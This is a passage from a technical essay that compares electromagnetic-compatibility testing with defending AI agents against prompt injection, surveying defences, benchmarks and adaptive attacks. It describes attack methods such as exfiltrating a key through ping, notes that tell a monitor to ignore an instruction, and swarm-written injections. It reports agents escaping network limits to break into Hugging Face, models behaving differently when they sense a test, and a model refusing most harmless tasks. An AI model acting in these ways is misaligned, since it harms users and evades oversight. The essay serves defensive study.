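Looking inside a variable normally makes the context untrusted, which blocks many later actions. A policy can make an exception for very short answers. If the planner asks whether an email requests a meeting, the yes-or-no answer carries a single bit, too little to hold an instruction. An attacker could still make the answer wrong, but couldn't use it to name a new recipient or action.

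The policy check is what provides the guarantee. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The hidden variables let the agent do more work under those checks, as the task completion rates without attacks show:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
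| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Share of tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

The last row explains many of the losses in banking and Slack. If the user asks the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, the file has to determine the agent's actions, which the policy forbids. Other losses came from GPT-4o mishandling the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completed 68% of the travel tasks.

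FIDES's guarantee has limits too. An observer can still learn something from which tools the agent calls, and a planted sentence can still make a summary wrong. The guarantee also depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues labelled every data field that an AgentDojo attack targets as untrusted, which a company can't do for attacks it hasn't seen. They also assume that user messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy, so a poisoned tool description would reach the planner, as would a stranger's thread that the user forwards. An owner who uses either design still needs the channel list, because a channel with the wrong label gets no protection.

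### What isolation costs

An early summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks while completing about as many tasks as an undefended agent. Later tests found a larger drop in completed tasks, and the size of the drop depends on the model and the type of work.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks with five models. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models probably lose less because the planning model has to write a working program before it has seen any data. *ActGuard* (2026) reports that on AgentDyn, another benchmark, CaMeL with DeepSeek-V4-Flash let no attacks through but completed no tasks under attack, while the undefended agent completed 35%.

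Working through a screen is harder still. Foerster and colleagues report that an isolated agent kept up to 57% of the performance of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It completed 62 of 109 tasks when allowed five attempts at each, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt.

Isolation can also be slow. In tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of 165 seconds per AgentDojo task, compared with 11 seconds for the undefended agent. Few buyers would mind waiting three minutes for an agent to arrange a call, but the delay would be a problem for an agent that answers customers.

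### Checks on tool calls

A separate check on each tool call works more like the error detection in IEEE 1848. The model can read anything, but the check stops it from acting on a mistake. How well this works depends heavily on who writes the rules. In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's own model writes a policy or plan, which code then enforces. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compares these three defences with CaMeL and with its own design on 15 open models, most of them small.

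| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.66% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 3.12% | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 1.54% | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

Progent's model-written policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. When CaMeL's model made a mistake, it usually produced a program that wouldn't run, which happened in up to 68% of runs for one model. That kind of failure leaves the user's task undone but doesn't help the attacker.

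In CapLite, the model plans every action that changes something before it reads any outside data. Ordinary code then checks that each recipient, amount and object appears in the user's request. If the buyer asks for a call with sales@timber.example, the agent can't write to any other address. If the buyer writes only "the timber company", the address isn't in the request, so CapLite asks for confirmation. The tests counted every such question as a failure, so CapLite would do somewhat better with a person available to answer. CapLite doesn't restrict what the agent writes in the body of a message or prevent a planted sentence from appearing in the agent's final answer.

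CapLite also stops at the first refusal, which is a reasonable safe state for a single booking. But if the agent has to cancel one call before booking another, it could stop between the two and leave the buyer with no call. Designers therefore need to decide what a safe state is for each task. For the supplier-meeting agent, it might mean restoring the original booking and telling the buyer.

### Limits on tools, and approval

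The simplest control is to withhold tools and data that the job doesn't require. The Frontier Model Forum recommends looking for three properties that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. The supplier-meeting agent has all three. If the harness lets it send email only to approved suppliers, a planted request to forward quotes to a stranger fails even if the model follows it. A dishonest supplier on the approved list could still ask for the quotes, so the company might also block the agent from opening other suppliers' messages during the task.

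Limits on an agent have to cover every route by which data can leave. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a version of Claude Code that asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read a secret key and run `ping` on an address containing that key. Looking up the address sent the key to the attacker's server. Limits on network access can also be too coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, an attacker can have it send confidential data in a plausible message, so the system has to check individual calls.

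A refusal works only if software enforces it. A harness that blocked installation commands until a person lifted the block would have stopped the agent in the Cincinnati lab on its first attempt.

Some legitimate actions are hard to undo, such as sending a contract or making a payment. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that the agent ask a person before taking them. But people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them, which the Forum warns can create an illusion of oversight. An agent that arranges 50 calls a week shouldn't ask about each one. It could book calls with known suppliers by itself and ask only before inviting someone new. The request should show the full address and message.

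### Filters

A filter inspects text before the model reads it and blocks or rewrites anything that looks like an attack. Filters are easy to add to an existing agent, but their results vary widely.

In *The Devil is in the Context*, two filters, DeBERTa and PromptArmor, each cut attack success from 17.5% to 7.5%, but the agent completed 40% of its tasks with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, so there were probably only about 40 cases. With so few, the drop from seven successful attacks to three could be chance, while the difference in completed tasks is too large to be explained that way.

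*CAITLYN* (2026) reports a similar problem with a filter that lowered attack success from 16.8% to 3.2% on tasks from AgentDojo but also raised false alarms in 57.7% of harmless runs. On the same tasks, a language model acting as a judge allowed no successful attacks and raised no false alarms. A company that had tested the judge only on AgentDojo would have been far too confident in it, because on a different benchmark it lowered attack success only from 33.3% to 24.2%.

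Paraphrasing retrieved text before an agent reads it can work better than blocking suspicious text. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tests defences against planted instructions that imitate the professional language around them. In three families of models, paraphrasing reduced these attacks more than a filter based on Llama Guard 4 did. But a defence that halved attack success for Claude Haiku might do nothing for Llama 3.1 8B. Paraphrasing could also change a price or a date, so a tester would need to check that the text can still influence the agent in the ways it is permitted to.

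Even a perfect attack filter would let the paragraph about sawmill tours through.

### Training models to rank instructions

AI companies also train models to give more weight to some sources than others. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's version, in which system messages come first, followed by developers' messages, users' messages and tool results. Let $B_0$ be all possible responses and $C_i$ the responses that the instructions at rank $i$ would accept. Starting from the top rank, the acceptable responses are

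$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with everything above it. Taken literally, this rule allows the model to follow a request for recent quotes in a supplier's price list, because that request doesn't conflict with the buyer's request for a call. The model could satisfy both, as GPT-5 often did in INFUSE. The request for quotes creates a conflict only if the system prompt forbids sending them to outsiders.

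To train the model, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks with a firm rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that checks whether the answer obeys the rule. Another model repeatedly tried to write a lower-ranked message that made the model being trained break the rule. Some tasks were harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing these counted as a failure. When training left out these harmless requests, the model refused too much.

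After this training, GPT-5 Mini resisted all the attacks in OpenAI's internal test of planted instructions, up from 44%. On the public test CyberSecEval 2, its score rose only from 88% to 91%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model, 11.7% with the trained one, and 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked its answers. The tasks were of the same types as those in training, so the figures don't measure how well the training protects an agent that reads email. The training also made the model slightly worse in ordinary conversations, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

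### Training or architecture

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits outside it. Users' requests are often ambiguous, and a small change in the input can change what a model does, so the model's judgement can't be the only barrier. An explicit rule lets people see why an action was allowed, and tightening the rule can only reduce the actions it permits. Willison similarly argues that a filter with a 99% detection rate is a failure in security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%.

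The case for training rests partly on how much models have improved. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL could not improve on that result and could only reduce the number of tasks the model completed. They caution that stronger attacks written to exploit the model's weaknesses might still succeed. Training can also help where rules on tool calls are ineffective. Nguyen and colleagues adapted CaMeL and Progent for agents that type commands, and neither measurably lowered attack success. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the adapted Progent was associated with a rise in attack success from 6.5% to 27.1%. Only Meta-SecAlign, a model with special training, did measurably better than the version without that training. A likely reason the rules didn't help is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so it is hard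 to write rules that block harmful commands but allow useful ones. Nguyen and colleagues limit the conclusion to their own adaptations, and *The Devil is in the Context* found no benefit from SecAlign in its cases.

Each approach can also fail. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues gave it, perhaps because it had learned to associate that benchmark with attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a failure of the other approach. OpenAI's agents, running internal evaluations with some safeguards off, got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper reasonably attributes this to an incomplete barrier, but anyone who relies on a barrier has to find every such gap before a capable agent does.

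Much of the disagreement is about what counts as enough evidence. A low attack success rate will persuade people who expect future attacks to resemble those in the test, but people who expect new kinds of attack will want a limit that holds whatever the model reads. For actions such as payments, where one mistake can do serious harm and the rules are easy to state, architectural limits are the better choice. For open-ended work such as programming, strict isolation prevents the agent from completing too many tasks, and a well-trained model with limited permissions is more practical. The two approaches also complement each other, since better models lose fewer tasks under CaMeL.

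The furniture company has less to decide, because it can choose a model but can't retrain most of the leading ones. It can change the harness, though. Two rules in ordinary code would cover much of the risk: one booking per request, and no email to anyone outside the supplier list without the buyer's approval. The tester should then repeat both the neutral and the altered runs to find out how many legitimate calls the new rules block.

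## Where the comparison with electromagnetic interference fails

Engineers developed EMC methods for disturbances that are measurable and mostly accidental. Text that steers an agent is hard to measure and often deliberate, so testers need to adapt some of the methods for agents, and a few don't apply at all.

### Useful and harmful text look alike

The temperature controller in the worked example misread its sensor in a radio field at 160 MHz. A tank's temperature changes over minutes, so the sensor's true signal contains almost nothing above a few hertz. A low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and blocks fast ones, can therefore remove most of the interference. The simplest kind passes a fraction

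$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (f/f_c)^2}}$$

of a signal at frequency $f$, where $f_c$ is the cut-off frequency. With a cut-off of 10 Hz, about one sixteen-millionth of the 160 MHz wave would get through. Real filters do much worse at such frequencies. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of more than 80 publications on deliberate electromagnetic interference, note that a short piece of connecting wire can leave a device vulnerable even with a very expensive filter. But the principle is sound, and the engineer doesn't need to know where the wave came from.

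Text has no equivalent of frequency. The paragraph saying that new customers usually tour the sawmill on Thursdays is useful if the buyer has asked about visits, and a disturbance if the buyer only wants a call. The words are the same in both cases, so a filter that reads only the paragraph can't distinguish them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. People could forge the tones, and the industry eventually moved control signals to a separate channel.

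EMC engineers also face interference inside the band they want to keep, and it can get there from far outside. Amplifiers are slightly non-linear, so an input $x$ produces an output of roughly $ax + bx^2$. If $x$ is a radio wave $A(t)\cos(2\pi f t)$ whose strength $A(t)$ varies slowly, the squared term is

$$bx^2 = \tfrac{b}{2}A(t)^2 + \tfrac{b}{2}A(t)^2\cos(4\pi f t).$$

The second part is another radio wave, which a filter can remove. The first part varies as slowly as $A(t)$, so after the amplifier no filter can separate it from a real signal. Attackers have used this effect to send voice commands to a phone by radio, through its microphone circuit.

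Engineers can also deal with such cases by sending a signal down a pair of wires and subtracting one from the other, which cancels any interference that affects both equally. Or they can replace the wire with an optical fibre, which doesn't pick up radio waves. Jiang and colleagues rate fibre as highly robust and paired wires as only moderately so, because attackers have learned to disturb the two wires unequally. Both methods depend on the route the signal took rather than on whether it looks suspicious, just as CaMeL and FIDES depend on a record of where text came from.

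This difference is therefore a reason not to rely on text filters as the main defence, but it is not a reason to avoid listing or isolating channels. It also makes agents harder to protect. An engineer can often remove most electromagnetic interference with a simple filter and use more difficult measures only for what remains, but an agent's designer needs those measures from the start.

### Text has no agreed scale of strength

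A field of 10 V/m means the same thing in every laboratory, so a buyer can ask for a margin, such as equipment that withstands 20 V/m for a site where fields reach 10 V/m. But nobody can say what it would mean for one paragraph to be twice as strong as another. The grades for the sawmill paragraph are one tester's guesses, and an agent that passes the strong grade may still fail a weaker one.

However, stronger interference does not always have more effect in EMC. Some equipment works at the limit and fails below it, and deliberate attacks often need a voltage within a certain range. Jiang and colleagues give the example of changing a thermometer's reading from 70 to 80 degrees. If every 10 millivolts adds one degree, the attacker needs 100 millivolts. A full volt would push the reading to 170, which even a crude check would reject.

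EMC testers can handle such cases by raising the level in small steps. This works because levels lie on a single scale, and equipment that fails at 8 V/m will very probably also fail at 8.01 V/m. A tester can't step through possible paragraphs this way, because changing one word may make no difference or may reverse the result.

The nearest thing to a scale for text is the writer's skill. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, tests this with 100 scenarios. In each, the agent has tools from two unrelated fields, such as tutoring and health tracking. The user's request needs only the tools from the first field, and the attacker adds text to the last tool result. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is a particular call to a tool from the second field, such as recording a blood pressure reading.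 The call is usually harmless, so having learned to recognise dangerous requests helps a model little. The test mostly measures whether a tool result can determine the agent's next action, which is close to the definition of unwanted influence.

The attacker is a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent writes a text, sees how the target responds and tries again. The agents share notes and their best results. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the first 150 attempts all failed.

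| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% |

Resistance mostly falls as the attacker gets more capable, so capability is a little like field strength. But attack strength increases very unevenly from model to model. The three Flash models are almost interchangeable as attackers, and Gemini 4 Argon is far stronger. Argon resisted every attack by the Flash models, so those results could not have predicted that it would fail in 13% of scenarios against a copy of itself, or in 34% when the swarm used all 320 of its attempts. Google had switched off the defences that normally surround its models, so these percentages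 don't describe finished products.

The number of attempts works as a second scale. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every scenario were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The gap at a hundred attempts suggests that some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

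A tester can therefore define a pass by an attack budget, such as no success in 150 attempts by a named attacker. Other testers can repeat the test, at least while the attacker's model remains available. But the result doesn't establish a margin against later attackers, because nobody knows how much stronger next year's will be. In electromagnetic testing, by contrast, a laboratory will still be able to produce the same 10 V/m field in ten years.

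### Attackers adapt to the defence

An arc welder gives off the same interference whatever equipment is next to it, but an attacker can find out how a defence works and then search for text that gets past it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this to 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others were against users who try to get forbidden answers. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

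In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes some texts, scores the results, keeps the most promising texts and uses them to write the next batch. The table gives the results for eight of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | Method | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
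| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text with a separate model | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

With fixed attacks from AgentDojo, the rates had been as low as 1% for the first two and 2% for Meta-SecAlign.

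An attacker who knows how a defence works can write text to evade it, as one successful attack on MELON shows. The text contained a planted instruction and a note telling any system summarising the file to ignore that instruction. MELON's second run asks for a summary, so the model obeyed the note and made no suspicious call. MELON therefore had no call to match against the first run.

These rates are close to a worst case. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests they could see the filter's confidence score, which an outsider might not be able to see. Nasr and colleagues also warn against ranking the defences, because they tested different defences on different benchmarks. None of the 12 defences controls tool calls with rules in ordinary code, so the results are weak evidence about designs such as CaMeL.

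*AutoDojo* (2026) tested the PIGuard defence with GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack in that setup, but 28.0% of adapted attacks got through. Some defences that restrict the whole system still gave protection. Attacks also worked considerably better when the user's request left details open, which is another reason to include vague requests when looking for an agent's most susceptible task.

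In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A check written in ordinary code, which inspected outgoing replies, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. However, it is fairly easy for a program to search a reply for a known secret, and it would be much harder for one to judge whether a booking was what the buyer wanted.

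Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent's rules on tool calls with a small open model. The rules reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because they used a single handwritten template and a stronger attack might have worked.

An attack can also fail because the attacker is broken. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to test a new training method with an attack program that learns from its successes. In most configurations the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from, and *RAISED* rightly doesn't count those runs as evidence of robustness. An EMC tester can hold a probe in the field to confirm that the transmitter works. The equivalent for agents is to run the same attacker against an undefended agent first, and to discard the test if the attacker fails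 there too.

Kurakin and colleagues report that less than 1% of attacks carried over from a public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their swarm still succeeded in a third of its scenarios against the best Gemini model. Gemini 4 Argon was good at making the unrelated tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. One of the attacks that beat Prompt Sandwiching a year earlier did the same by presenting the attacker's request as a security check the agent had to complete first.

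Attackers also learn from one test to the next. When the swarm started with no saved strategies and couldn't store any, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios. When the swarm could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios, this fell to 5%. EMC testers may apply disturbances in any order because the disturbances don't adapt to earlier tests. An adaptive attacker, however, has more experience when it reaches the last channel in the table than it had at the first. The tester should either reset the attacker between channels or let it practise before the test begins.

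### Deliberate interference in EMC

EMC has a branch for deliberate interference, and its methods are much closer to those of Nasr and colleagues than to a compliance test. Jiang and colleagues divide attacks into disrupting ones, which only have to make a device malfunction, and controlling ones, which force it into a state the attacker has chosen. A controlling attack on the temperature controller, which might keep the pump off while the tank overheats, would involve four kinds of preparation.

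1. Buy an identical controller and find the frequency at which its wiring picks up the most energy.
2. Work out which false readings would keep the pump off.
3. Find out when the controller takes its readings, perhaps by listening to its own faint emissions, and time the interference to match.
4. Adjust the strength so that the false reading is low enough to stop the pump but still plausible.

A compliance test covers only part of the first step, since the tester searches for sensitive frequencies but applies a standard wave without aiming for any particular reading. A controller could pass and still be easy to control. Jiang and colleagues reject the common view that successful attacks show poor EMC design, because EMC practice balances protection with cost, size and performance and was never meant to provide complete security.

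People who attack agents can also practise on a copy, because anyone can use the same model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on the public competition, found strategies that worked in 21 of its 41 scenarios and across several model families. Success rates over 272,000 attempts ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Text attacks are easier to carry out in one important respect, because the attacker can be at any distance. A planted paragraph can reach every agent that reads the page. Most of the electromagnetic attacks in the review need the attacker to be close. The longest recorded distance is 7 cm for capacitive coupling and 15 cm for inductive coupling, though some radiated attacks have worked from more than 6 metres.

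Jiang and colleagues give shielding and filters low marks against a determined attacker. A shield that weakens interference by 40 decibels reduces its power by a factor of 10,000, but the attacker can compensate by sending 10,000 times as much. Measures that remove the path altogether do better, just as isolation does better than text filters, and so do checks on whether the readings make sense. More than 70 papers since 2013 have described attacks, but researchers have tested few of these defences on real devices.

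The review also found no systematic method for discovering every wire or circuit trace through which interference could enter a device. Engineers usually learn of an entry point from a successful attack and then fix it. Entry points are easier to find in agents, because the harness can record the whole context. EMC's branch for deliberate interference is a useful source of ideas about attackers, but it has no established test that an agent's owner could adopt unchanged.

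### The agent in use may differ from the agent in the test

Equipment can't recognise a test chamber, but an AI model may treat a situation as a test and let that shape its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts. The effect doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use.

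Type approval lets a manufacturer test one unit and sell thousands like it. This assumes that the units match, which is only roughly true even of equipment. If the furniture company gives the same agent to fifty buyers, the copies are identical on the first day, unlike fifty controllers. A month later, each copy has its own memory, some have extra tools, and the provider may have replaced the model.

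A new model can change the results greatly. Against the full 320 attempts of the strongest swarm, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash resisted in 1%, 6% and 10% of scenarios, and Gemini 4 Argon in 66%. An upgrade can also improve one kind of safety and worsen another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But in tests of its behavior as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

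With software, unlike hardware, the company can save the agent's memory and tool list on the day of the test and restore them exactly. It can also keep using the same model version for as long as the provider offers it. A pass then applies to that saved configuration instead of a product name. Restoring the old memory would delete everything the agent has since learned about its buyer, so most owners will prefer to let the memory change and repeat part of the test.

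### Few rules limit what agents read

Emission limits reduce the interference that equipment has to withstand. They work partly because stray emissions are a by-product that manufacturers can cut without making their devices less useful. Few comparable rules apply to the published content that agents read. Someone who plants an instruction to steal money may be breaking fraud laws, but someone who publishes an ordinary web page has no duty to check how it affects agents.

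A general limit would also be hard to write, because a rule strict enough to keep posts like the Cincinnati thread away from agents would restrict a lot of normal writing.

EMC relies on immunity as well as emission limits, because some equipment has to work near radio transmitters. Most text on the web is like a transmitter's signal in that someone sends it out on purpose, so most of an agent's protection has to come from its own immunity.

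Limits are still possible where someone controls the source. A marketplace for agent skills can refuse a skill that tells agents to save strangers' comments. A company can also test what its own agent sends out by planting a harmless instruction in an incoming email, such as a request to mention a certain colour, and checking whether the agent's outgoing messages repeat the instruction. An agent that passes on such instructions could spread an attack to the company's suppliers' agents even if it never follows them itself.

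### Which practices transfer

| EMC practice | Does it transfer? | Use with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Listing every port, including the case | Yes | List every channel, including unlabelled text in the context |
| Writing pass criteria before the test | Yes | State what each channel may influence |
| Testing the most susceptible mode | Yes | Look for the most susceptible request, including vague ones |
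| Giving a reason for each omitted test | Yes | Record why a channel doesn't apply, and check again when the agent changes |
| Detecting errors and moving to a safe state | Yes | Check tool calls in ordinary code, and decide what a safe state is for each task |
| Applying one disturbance at a time, in any order | With changes | Add combinations, and control what an adaptive attacker learns between tests |
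| Standard disturbances at set levels | With changes | Use fixed texts for comparison, plus a named attacker with a set number of attempts |
| Finding the threshold of susceptibility | With changes | Measure a failure rate at every grade, because the order of the grades can vary |
| Filtering and shielding | With changes | Separate content by where it came from, and use text filters only as an extra |
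| Type approval | With changes | Approve a saved configuration, with an expiry date |
| Emission tests | With changes | Check whether the agent passes on instructions it has read |
| Margins in decibels | No | Text has no unit of strength |
| Stepping through a continuous range | No | Similar texts can have very different effects |
| Relying on legal limits for other people's emissions | No | Assume that anyone can publish anything |
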